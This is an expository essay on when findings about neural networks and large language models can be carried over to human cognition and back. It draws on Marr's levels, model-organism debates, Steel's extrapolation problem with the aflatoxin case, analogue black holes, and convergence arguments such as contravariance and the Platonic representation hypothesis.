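# When findings about AI systems hold for human minds, and the reverse

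## Kinds of claim that pass between AI systems and human minds

Artificial neural networks are computer programs, loosely inspired by the brain, that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Cognitive scientists use them to draw conclusions about human thought, and AI researchers use the methods and findings of human psychology to draw conclusions about networks. Neither practice is new. Frank Rosenblatt, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and several other pioneers of the field trained in psychology or neuroscience, as Hein (2024) recounts in *On the Epistemic Functions of Neural Network Models in Cognitive Science*. But large language models (LLMs), networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word piece, now answer questions that psychologists wrote for people, and often answer them as people do.

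The Linda problem is a good example. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked participants whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second option, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018). But the second option can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

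In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3, an LLM from OpenAI, the Linda problem, which describes a woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. GPT-3 chose the feminist bank teller, as most people do.

People draw different conclusions from a result like this. Some conclude that GPT-3 has a human bias in its reasoning. Others take the result as evidence about human learning. If a system that has processed only text makes the error, perhaps statistical learning is enough to produce it. One can also use the LLM to predict how people would answer questions nobody has yet asked them. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, points out that the same experiment can be used to support all three conclusions. Sceptics suspect that GPT-3 made the error simply because the famous puzzle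 was in its training text.

Binz and Schulz shared that suspicion. They gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems, and all twelve answers were either correct or wrong in the usual human way. Then they altered the wording. One of the original problems concerns a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green. When the altered version asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. Later LLMs answer the Linda problem differently, and their answers are not always stable. In *Does ChatGPT have Theory of Mind?* (2023), GPT-4 was right every time under three wordings of the prompt, two times in three under a fourth, and never under a fifth.

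### What a network is and how it produces an answer

A network consists of simple units in layers. The first layer takes in the data, the last layer gives the output, and one or more "hidden" layers lie between them. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit adds up the weighted signals that reach it, passes the sum through a simple function, and sends the result on.

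Training sets the network's weights automatically. The network produces an output for an example, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the computer shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. This repeats an enormous number of times. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on hundreds of billions of words.

A network's internal activity is the set of values its units take while it processes a particular input. Researchers can record all of these values, switch units off, or change the input slightly and see what happens. They have nothing like that access to a living brain. This access does not guarantee understanding, however. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that automatically tuning billions of numbers makes it hard to tell what any one of them is for, or what procedure they carry out together.

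An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) describes how it produces text. The network takes in all the tokens so far and, in one pass through its layers, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until it reaches a stopping point. Some set-ups pick the token at random in proportion to its probability. Binz and Schulz had GPT-3 take the most probable token each time, so its "choice" of the feminist bank teller means that this answer was the most likely continuation of the text about Linda. Developers train more recent LLMs further, for example to follow instructions or write out intermediate steps before answering.

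Engineers call any trained network a "model". In the older scientific sense, a model is a stand-in for something else, as a wind-tunnel miniature is for an aircraft. Researchers disagree about whether a network is a model of the human mind in this older sense.

### Four claims of rising strength

When a network and a person give the same answer, a researcher may claim only that their outputs match. A stronger claim is that they are solving the same problem. A still stronger claim is that they solve it by the same steps, and one stronger than that is that the same physical organisation carries out those steps.

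The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), gave the standard account of why one kind of claim can hold for two systems when another does not. He held that understanding an information-processing system requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what the register does and why. It adds, because the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow, such as that the order of the goods should not affect the total and that buying nothing should cost nothing, define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The implementation level concerns the wires and transistors. Marr observed that a child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register, though the two are physically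 quite different. He thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice open at each.

| Claim | Marr's level | What it would mean for the Linda problem |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs match | None yet: this is the observation to explain | The LLM and most people pick the same option |
| The same problem is being solved | Computational | Both are judging, say, how well Linda fits each description |
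| The same steps are used | Algorithmic | Both compare her with a typical feminist and a typical bank teller, and answer from the comparison |
| The same physical organisation is present | Implementation | Similarly connected parts carry out those steps |

A match in outputs is more informative when it covers a pattern of errors rather than one shared answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pattern. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equals zero. When experimenters ask people for the four probabilities separately, the total deviates systematically from zero, and the total from GPT-4's judgments deviates in a similar way. A match is also more informative on new problems, because an LLM cannot have memorised them. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson,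 Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a theory of human reasoning to generate 383 new problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy. In an older puzzle of this kind, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? It does not follow, but 60% of people in one study said yes. When 38 LLMs were tested on the new problems, the more capable ones made a larger share of their errors in the predicted human way, though the correlation was modest (0.36). The researchers claimed only that the error patterns overlap, whatever the mechanisms behind them.

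Papers often call this sort of match "alignment", meaning correspondence with human data, as in the "behavioral alignment" of the subtitle to *Pixels over Symbols* (2026). This sense is unrelated to the other common one, from AI safety, in which an aligned AI system acts as its developers intend.

Whether two systems solve the same problem is harder to establish, because an experiment only samples their behaviour. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns 1 to 5, so it seems to repeat its input. But when it receives 6, it returns 126. Its rule is (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, and the product is zero for the first five numbers. The question about the black cab similarly showed that GPT-3 was not solving the problem its other answers had suggested.

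LLMs may also be solving a different problem from humans, namely predicting text. Ku and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. A person counting has no such reason to do worse at 29. But Ku and colleagues also argue that predicting text accurately requires implicit inferences about the events it describes, so an LLM could at least sometimes be solving something close to the human problem in order to predict text.

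The third claim concerns steps, and is usually described in terms from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. To be strongly equivalent, as Pylyshyn used the term in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), they must also run the same algorithm on the same "functional architecture", meaning the same set of basic operations. For example, suppose the program in Flanagan's computer ends by adding (2n − n) instead of n. Its output is the same for every input, but the machine passes through an extra state on the way to each answer. Under Buller's more precise definition, every intermediate state of one procedure must have exactly one counterpart in the other, and the counterparts must occur in the same order.

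Answers alone therefore cannot establish strong equivalence, and psychologists look for traces of the intermediate states, such as reaction times and errors. In a 1966 experiment that Buller cites, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of up to six digits and then asked whether a given digit had been on it. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. That suggests they scanned the whole list every time, even after finding the digit. A search that stopped at the digit would have produced the same answers. Errors are useful because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for how the brain combines the images from the two eyes because of this kind of evidence, but they kept their account of the problem.

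The reasons that people and models give for an answer can suggest how they reached it, but may not be accurate. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes an experiment with a rewritten Linda problem in which people who answered correctly understood that a conjunction is less probable than its parts. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave the correct answer too, but apparently because the woman in the story had not confirmed her interest in reading. This looks like the same output reached by different steps. But Pylyshyn warned that people's reports of their own thinking can be rationalisations after the fact. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* about the reasoning that LLMs write out, which is at best a partial record of the computation behind the answer. They also consider Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers,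 and propose a looser one. They call the looser standard "strong equivalence", which was Pylyshyn's name for his own, and rename his "hard".

An LLM's answers give the least support to claims that it is physically organised like a brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) divides Marr's implementation level into three parts: a system's intrinsic causal structure, its functions as an organism, and its coupling to an environment. A network could resemble a brain in the first without having anything like the other two. A physical resemblance also wouldn't settle whether the network and the brain follow the same steps, since the same computer can run many different programs.

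### Two directions and three uses

An inference runs from a source, the system that researchers studied, to a target, the system their conclusion is about. The source may be people and the target an LLM. Psychologists have long known that people more readily judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion. That gave experimenters a reason to look for the same weakness in LLMs, and they found it. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, gives an example in the other direction. Critics of neural networks had argued since the 1980s that networks could not account for the way people recombine familiar elements into new wholes, unless they merely implemented a system of symbols and rules. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network with no built-in rules of combination on a stream of small artificial languages, and it then handled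 new combinations with human-like accuracy and errors. The result weakens one argument for built-in rules in people, but Millière leaves open whether people use the same mechanism as the network.

An author can also deliberately make a weaker claim. *The New Associationism* (2026) draws its lesson about human minds from the general structure of learning in today's AI, and sets aside whether brains contain anything like a transformer, the design behind current LLMs.

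How closely a network must resemble the human mind to support an inference depends on what the network is used for. Generating hypotheses is the least demanding use. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) recommends studying the network as a proxy, since it allows far more experimentation than a person does, and checking its predictions against human behaviour. Biologists use model organisms such as the mouse in a partly similar way. Researchers need hardly any prior reason to expect a resemblance, because if the network is a poor guide, the human experiment will reveal it and only some effort will have been wasted.

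Using a network to test a hypothesis about people requires more, and the requirements depend on the hypothesis. A network that acquires an ability without innate rules is evidence against the hypothesis that the ability requires them, whether or not the network follows the same steps as a person. Ong notes that this logic is asymmetric. Success shows that certain ingredients are sufficient, but failure does not show that a missing ingredient is necessary, because a newer network may succeed without it. Even a success is weak evidence about children if the network had advantages they lack, and most LLMs process vastly more words than a child hears. A network can test a hypothesis about how people reach their answers only if it shares the relevant steps.

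The third use is to replace human data, as when researchers prompt an LLM to answer as a participant would and never run the study on people, so no later experiment reveals the mistakes. The LLM need not reach its answers by the same steps as people if the answers are accurate for the people and questions being studied, including questions on which there are no human data. A record of past matches supports that accuracy only to the extent that there is reason to expect the matches to continue. GPT-3 gave human-like answers to all twelve of the classic problems, but not to a question about a black cab.

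## How biology and physics reason from a stand-in to its target

Scientists in other fields also need a reason to expect a stand-in to keep matching its target. Toxicologists test suspected poisons on rats because they can't test them on people, and some physicists use flowing fluids as stand-ins for black holes, which they can't get near. Long before LLMs existed, philosophers of science were debating when such inferences hold, and much of what they worked out applies to any stand-in and target.

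### Which unknown similarities are worth a bet

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted a model's features into three groups. The positive analogy consists of features the model shares with its target, the negative analogy of features on which they differ, and the neutral analogy of features not yet known to belong to either group. In her example, billiard balls stand in for the molecules of a gas. Both move and collide, but molecules have no colour. A scientist can learn something new about gases only from the neutral features, any of which may turn out not to be shared. Niels Bohr's model of the atom fitted hydrogen well, but its neutral analogies proved negative for atoms with more than one electron, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

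Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy, because an extra similarity can weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they live on Mars too. Mars today resembles those lakes more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But the argument is stronger for the warmer Mars, because cold makes life less likely.

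Hesse proposed that a neutral feature is worth betting on when, in the source, it is causally connected to the features that the two systems share. There must also be no strong reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation holds in the target, and the known differences must not include anything essential. Physicists developed the theory of heat with the help of an analogy to fluid flow. On Hesse's account that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. (She also required some observable resemblance, which would rule out many successful analogies in mathematics and physics.)

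Her critics find these conditions too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell. The laboratory fluid was also attracted to metal points, so he predicted that lightning would be too. The prediction was worth testing, even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. It is also impossible to tell which differences between two systems are essential without knowing what the inference is. Paul Bartha's 2010 revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, takes account of this by requiring a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the projected one, and no known difference in anything on which that connection depends. An argument that meets these requirements shows that a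 hypothesis deserves investigation, but not how probable it is.

Applying Bartha's test to GPT-3 and the Linda problem means asking what caused GPT-3's error. If the sceptics are right that the error came from having the puzzle in the training text, then the fact that people give the same answer is no reason to expect any further similarity, because most human participants had never read about the puzzle.

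### Model organisms: samples or representations

Biologists rely heavily on a few species. Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, in *What's So Special about Model Organisms?* (2011), distinguish a model organism from an animal that suits a particular experiment. Physiologists studied the squid because its unusually thick nerve fibres made one phenomenon easy to observe. Biologists study the fruit fly or the mouse to understand many phenomena, from genes to behaviour, and hope to apply the results to a very wide range of other organisms. Ankeny and Leonelli call this range the model's representational scope, and the phenomena its representational target. A model organism also depends on a community of researchers who maintain standard strains and shared databases, so that findings from different laboratories fit together. Networks that anyone can download and study partly meet these conditions.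 A commercial LLM is less suitable because its developer may alter or withdraw it.

On Ankeny and Leonelli's account, researchers use the fly to represent other organisms, which makes it a model in the full sense. Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie disagree in *Model Organisms Are Not (Theoretical) Models* (2015). They contrast model organisms with theoretical models such as the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall. A theorist justifies using those equations by pointing to explicit, known correspondences with real populations. A geneticist who finds a mechanism in the fly and expects it in other animals has usually not compared them feature by feature. The fly is more like a sample from a wider class, and common ancestry is often the reason to expect other members to resemble it.

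The disagreement affects what a researcher has to show. If the source is a sample, the researcher needs evidence that the target belongs to the same class and that the class is uniform in the relevant respect. If the source is a representation, the researcher needs evidence for the correspondences between it and the target. Networks and humans have no common ancestor, so anyone who treats a network as a sample needs another reason to put the two in one class.

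### The problem of extrapolation

Common ancestry is an unreliable guide to whether a finding carries over, even within biology. *Interspecies extrapolation in carcinogenesis* (Gold, Bernstein and colleagues, 1989) compared 392 chemicals that laboratories had tested for cancer in both rats and mice. Of the chemicals that caused cancer in rats, 76% also did so in mice, and of those that caused cancer in mice, 70% also did so in rats. About half of the chemicals in the larger database caused cancer in at least one test, so a result in one rodent is informative about the other, but the inference is wrong in roughly a quarter of cases or more. Humans are much more distantly related to rats and mice than those species are to each other.

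The philosopher Daniel Steel wrote about this difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He uses "extrapolation" to mean carrying a causal finding from one population to another when the two may differ in ways that affect it. The easiest policy, which he calls simple induction, is to assume that the finding holds in related populations unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. But populations can meet a standard of relatedness and still differ in the relevant mechanism. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, that the inference is easier to justify when researchers know less about the two populations, because they have fewer reasons to suspect a difference. Simple induction also provides no guidance on what to do once somebody has found a difference.

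An obvious remedy is to check that the same mechanism operates in both populations, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study a stand-in because they can't study the target well enough directly. To know that the stand-in is suitable, they must know that it resembles the target in the causally relevant respects. If they knew that much about the target, they would hardly need the stand-in. Some philosophers reply that a finding in the stand-in is a hypothesis to test in the target. That works when the test is possible, but researchers often turn to a stand-in because testing the target would be impossible or unethical.

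Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, relies on the fact that partial knowledge of the target may be enough. Researchers first work out the chain of causes in the source, stage by stage. They then compare source and target at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in a way that would change the conclusion. They can skip stages where they have good reason to expect no important difference.

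Late stages of a causal process are especially useful to compare. Suppose a cause leads to an effect through stages A, B, C and D, and experimenters can observe only D in the target. If any important difference between the stand-in and the target at B or C would also produce a difference at D, then a match at D is evidence that B and C match too. This inference fails if differences at B and C could cancel out, or if the cause can also reach the effect by a route that bypasses D.

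### Aflatoxin in mice, rats and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on groundnuts and other foods. *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) reviews six decades of research on B1, the most potent form. B1 causes liver cancer in rats, and 8 parts per billion in the diet gave tumours to 70% of rainbow trout, but even 150,000 parts per billion produced none in a standard strain of laboratory mouse. People who eat more aflatoxin get liver cancer more often, but something else might explain that correlation, and a trial that fed it to people would be unethical. Toxicologists therefore had to decide whether humans respond more like rats or mice.

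Aflatoxin does little damage until the liver processes it. In phase I, liver enzymes oxidise it into an unstable compound called an epoxide, which can bind to DNA and form adducts that lead to mutations. In phase II, other enzymes can make the epoxide harmless before it reaches the DNA by joining it to a small molecule called glutathione. The risk of cancer therefore depends on how much epoxide the liver makes and how much of it escapes phase II.

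All three species make the epoxide, but mouse liver makes it fastest, at nearly twice the rate of rat liver and about five times the rate of human liver under the same laboratory conditions. Comparing only phase I would have been misleading, because the important difference is in phase II. One study found the mouse's detoxifying activity to be about 50 times the rat's, another found it to be 10 times the rat's, and both found little or no measurable activity in human liver. In a direct comparison, mice had 1.2% as much aflatoxin bound to their liver DNA as rats did.

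Experimenters then altered phase II to see whether it explained the difference between mice and rats. When they depleted glutathione in mice, the binding of aflatoxin to DNA rose 30-fold. Mice that lacked the gene for the main detoxifying enzyme formed 112 times as many adducts as ordinary mice. In rats, chemicals that switch on a closely related enzyme greatly reduced the damage to DNA and made the animals resistant to liver tumours. Both kinds of experiment suggest that phase II does explain the difference, and human liver resembles rat liver in phase II.

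Later steps in the process that leads to cancer provided more evidence. According to Steel, as quoted by Trott, aflatoxin bound to DNA in rat liver at sites containing guanine, one of the four DNA bases. Cells where this happened had unusually many mutations that replaced guanine–cytosine pairs with adenine–thymine pairs. The same kind of mutation appeared in human cells in the laboratory, and in activated cancer genes from exposed rats but not from unexposed ones. Steel could conclude that the rat is the better model without anyone having to observe the whole path from food to tumour in a person.

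The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Steel reported that aflatoxin produced more adducts in humans than in rats, which suggested that the danger to rats might be a lower limit on the danger to people. Trott objects that part of the evidence compared human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, so the setting might explain the difference. The review *Aflatoxin B1* describes a more recent comparison of cultured liver cells from the three species, in which the rat cells had the most adducts. People also differ from one another. About half lack the gene GSTM1, and Eaton and colleagues report an experiment in which liver cells without it formed three times as many adducts as cells with it.

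### Do all the relevant differences have to be absent?

Some philosophers argue that, for most questions in medicine, animals can't support causal conclusions about people. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, accept animals as a source of hypotheses but not as a way to test them. They argue that a test requires the animal and the human to have no causally relevant differences. Otherwise a researcher can't tell whether an animal result reflects a mechanism they share.

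Similar functions do not imply similar mechanisms. Air flows through a bird's lungs in one direction, and in and out of a mammal's, but both supply the blood with oxygen. Rats, pigs and humans can all dispose of the chemical phenol, but humans process 80% of it by sulphation and 12% by glucuronidation. In rats the figures are 45% and 40%, whereas pigs use glucuronidation for about 95%.

LaFollette and Shanks don't think partial similarity is enough either. Suppose two species share mechanisms a, b and c, but one also has d and e while the other has x and y. A result that depends on a, b and c will carry over only if those mechanisms work independently of the rest. In an evolved organism the parts usually interact, so a small difference in one can change what the others do. Researchers could show that the interactions don't affect the result by studying humans in detail, but that leads back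 to the extrapolator's circle.

LaFollette and Shanks also reject the defence that animal testing has a good record. The philosopher Ronald Giere observed that all of the roughly thirty agents known to cause cancer in humans also cause it in rats at high doses. They reply that in one set of tests, 19 out of 20 chemicals that probably do not cause cancer in humans caused it in rats. A test that comes out positive for almost everything will also come out positive for the chemicals that do cause cancer in humans. However, the sample was small, and rats do not react to everything, since only about half the chemicals in Gold and colleagues' database caused cancer in any test. Their other reply, which is harder to answer, is that if most of Giere's thirty agents belonged to one chemical family, agreement on them would be no guide to other families. The same objection applies to a record of matches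 between an LLM and human participants when the matches come mostly from famous experiments.

Steel's answer depends on how strong the conclusion is. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, sets out the theorem behind it. Suppose aflatoxin promotes cancer in rats, and none of the ways it acts in them reduces cancer. Suppose also that the mechanism is unblocked in at least some humans. Then aflatoxin promotes cancer in the human population. Differences between people and rats in body weight, metabolic rate and much else don't affect this conclusion, provided they don't block or reverse the mechanism in everyone. LaFollette and Shanks's condition is reasonable for calculating a human dose from a rat dose, but too strict for finding out whether the substance is dangerous to people at all.

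That is a good reply, but it justifies only modest conclusions and still requires some evidence from the target at the stages that matter. Russo adds that the theorem lets researchers infer a causal relation in the target but not its mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of causes and effects. This is a serious limit for cognitive scientists who want to know the steps behind people's answers.

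### Fluid analogues of black holes

Physicists can't examine black holes the way aflatoxin researchers could examine human cells. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint radiation, but the radiation from any known black hole would be much too weak to detect. William Unruh found a possible substitute in 1981. When a fluid speeds up until it flows faster than sound, sound waves beyond that point can't travel back upstream, much as light can't escape from a black hole. The equations for sound in such a fluid have the same form as those for waves near a black hole, and they predict a sound version of Hawking's radiation. Experimenters have since built systems of this kind, known as "dumb holes".

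Identical equations alone are not enough to carry a result from one system to the other. Electric current in a wire and water in a pipe also obey equations of the same form, but physicists know this because they have measured both. Radek Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2017) that an experiment on a fluid can still confirm a claim about real black holes when combined with what they call a universality argument.

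It is needed because Hawking's calculation relies on waves so short that known physics may not apply to them. The fluid equations similarly break down at the scale of individual molecules. Theoretical work suggests that the radiation should appear under a wide range of assumptions about what happens at these scales. If that is right, the microscopic differences between a fluid and a black hole don't matter for this effect. Observing the radiation in a fluid would then support the claim that it doesn't depend on such details, and so the claim that black holes radiate.

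Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg later developed the argument in terms of probability, with Stephan Hartmann. A simplified version shows what it depends on. Let H be the claim that black holes radiate, E the observation of the effect in a fluid, and U the claim that the effect is universal across both kinds of system. If E bears on H only through U, then

P(H | E) − P(H) = [P(H | U) − P(H | not U)] × [P(U | E) − P(U)].

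The left side is the amount by which the experiment raises the probability that black holes radiate. Suppose H has a probability of 0.9 if U is true and 0.4 if U is false, and the experiment raises the probability of U from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability of H then rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, from 0.65 to 0.80. If the experiment leaves the probability of U unchanged, the second bracket is zero and the experiment provides no evidence that black holes radiate.

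Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich argue that the reasoning begs the question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their objection, nobody knows whether the theoretical framework behind Hawking's calculation describes black holes. A fluid experiment can show that the effect doesn't depend on the microscopic details of fluids, but not that black holes belong to the same class as fluids, which U also claims. The experiment could still provide confirmation for someone with independent grounds for connecting the two, but repeating it in more fluids would not supply those grounds.

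### Networks as animal models

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the psychologist Michael McCloskey introduced to cognitive science the idea of treating neural networks as something like animal models. He focused on a network, tiny by present standards, that Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland had trained to pronounce written English words. It matched many findings about how people read, but McCloskey denied that it was a theory of reading. He argued that a device that reproduces what readers do explains nothing until somebody can say how it works and which of its features matter. He suggested that researchers choose a network thought to share important features with the human system, experiment on it in ways they could not experiment on people, and use what they learned to develop a theory of human cognition. Later researchers applied this approach to how children learn language.

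The proposal gives the network a useful role without assuming that it works as people do. Even if the network performs well, the researcher must still explain it and then show that the explanation applies to humans.

LLMs have made the idea more attractive, particularly for studying language. Trott's case in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?* begins with the lack of an alternative: researchers can study a rat's visual system in place of ours, but no animal has anything that could stand in for human language. Trott lists differences that weaken the comparison. A child hears far fewer words than an LLM processes in training, roughly ten million in ten years, and must first learn to pick them out from a stream of sound. Another large difference is that many LLMs have only ever processed text, but he considers this an advantage for some questions because it lets researchers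 ask how much of human linguistic behaviour language alone could explain. He adds that psychologists already rely on another imperfect stand-in when they draw conclusions about humanity from English-speaking university students.

Trott's review of Steel applies the extrapolator's circle to this work. He observes that cognitive scientists have discussed whether LLMs can serve as model organisms much more than which inferences such use would support. He recommends working through particular cases. To extrapolate the conjunction fallacy from an LLM to people, for instance, a researcher would have to find out what produces the error in the LLM, decide where people are most likely to differ, and look for evidence from people at that point. Trott thinks that many, perhaps most, extrapolations in biology and social science are premature, and that mechanisms are harder to identify in social science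 than in biology.

Lelonkiewicz, in *What can we learn from stochastic parrots?*, avoids much of this difficulty by relying less on the network. Like Carvalho and Lampinen, he wants findings from the network checked in people, which gives it a role close to the one LaFollette and Shanks allow animals. In his own work on statistical learning (how people pick up regularities from what they see or hear), the LLM's responses suggested a hypothesis that experiments with people later confirmed.

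When an experiment can't be done on humans, researchers have to compare the stages of the process in the stand-in and in humans instead. Toxicologists studying aflatoxin could compare phase II metabolism in mice and people because both livers contain recognisably related enzymes that act on the same compound. Networks lack this advantage, so before comparing an LLM with a person, researchers need a way to tell which step in one corresponds to which step in the other.

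## What could justify the inference when the two systems share no ancestry

A mouse resembles a human partly because they share ancestors, but any resemblance between a network and a human needs another explanation. One candidate is convergence. If a problem has few good solutions, unrelated systems that solve it may end up alike, which would be a reason to expect a network and a person to share a process. Another candidate is imitation. LLMs learn from text that people wrote, so their answers may match human answers because they have copied them, even if the underlying processes differ.

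### Hard tasks leave fewer solutions

Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently, an example of convergent evolution. In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins gave a reason to expect something similar of networks and brains. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, so two networks that succeed at a hard task are more likely to resemble each other than two that succeed at an easy one.

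*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) defines difficulty mathematically, which Cao and Yamins did not, and proves versions of the principle. In the paper, two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if weighted sums of one network's unit values, plus constants, reproduce the other's. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one network has its own counterpart in the other that responds to inputs in the same way, apart from a change of scale.

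Strong alignment sounds much harder to achieve, but weak alignment at two successive layers guarantees it for every unit that the task really uses. Between the two layers, each unit passes its total through a simple function, which in many networks turns negative values into zero. This puts a kink in the unit's response. Weighted sums can't smooth the kink away, so if the networks agree both before and after this step, their kinks must fall in the same places. The theorem states that

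share of units that match ≥ m / d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that any network of this design must use to do the task well enough. If a task forces a layer of 1,000 units to use 700 of them, at least 70% have a counterpart. Yamins and Nayebi use m as their measure of difficulty.

A second theorem extends the result by showing that if two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer and have no redundant units, their earlier layers are strongly aligned too, except at vanishingly rare settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that networks and brains will probably inevitably converge if both are minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether brains are minimal in this sense, or whether learning steers networks towards the exceptions.

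They also cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2025) on recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as input. Harder tasks made separately trained networks more alike in their activity but more different in their weights. Networks can therefore converge in what they compute without converging in every detail of how they are built.

The contravariance principle applies to systems that perform the same task, and an LLM continuing a text about Linda may not be performing the same task as a person judging probabilities. Choosing between two options is also easy, in that many different procedures would pick the feminist bank teller. The principle gives a better reason to expect shared processes in a harder task, such as recognising objects in photographs.

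### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes that as networks improve, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different tasks and different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same world.

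A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues gave Wikipedia images to vision networks and the images' captions to LLMs. For each image, they found its nearest neighbours in the vision network and counted how many of those neighbours' captions were also near the image's own caption in the LLM. The better an LLM was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another.

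They suggest three causes. Being good at many tasks rules out more solutions, as in contravariance. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and networks tend to favour simple solutions over complicated ones. They also show mathematically how convergence could come about in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of items that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to items a and b approaches, up to a constant,

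log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these frequencies would be the same for pictures as for captions. A network trained on either would then arrive at the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore expect full convergence only where the data carry enough of the same information. As they expected, more detailed captions produced closer matches. They also found that networks trained on text learn similarities between colours that resemble those people perceive. Counting which colours occur together in photographs gave roughly the same arrangement, which makes it harder to attribute the resemblance entirely to copying what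 people say about colour.

The match between vision networks and LLMs reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculate that unrelated networks would score about 0.01 for a single pair of layers, using 10 neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs. So 0.16 is well above chance, but most neighbours still differ.

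Some other measures of similarity are much easier to inflate. Networks with more units per layer can score higher by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both in 204 pairs of vision and language networks. They shuffled which captions went with which images, repeated the whole analysis, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. With centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, the correlation between an LLM's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With shared neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, and find little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement.

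That conclusion may be too strong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over all pairs of layers can itself remove the trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA scores still showed the trend, so they consider the question open. They are also sceptical of some evidence on the other side. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports agreement between networks on the tree that connects all the inputs with the shortest total length. But about 88% of the links that the networks shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the finding about neighbours.

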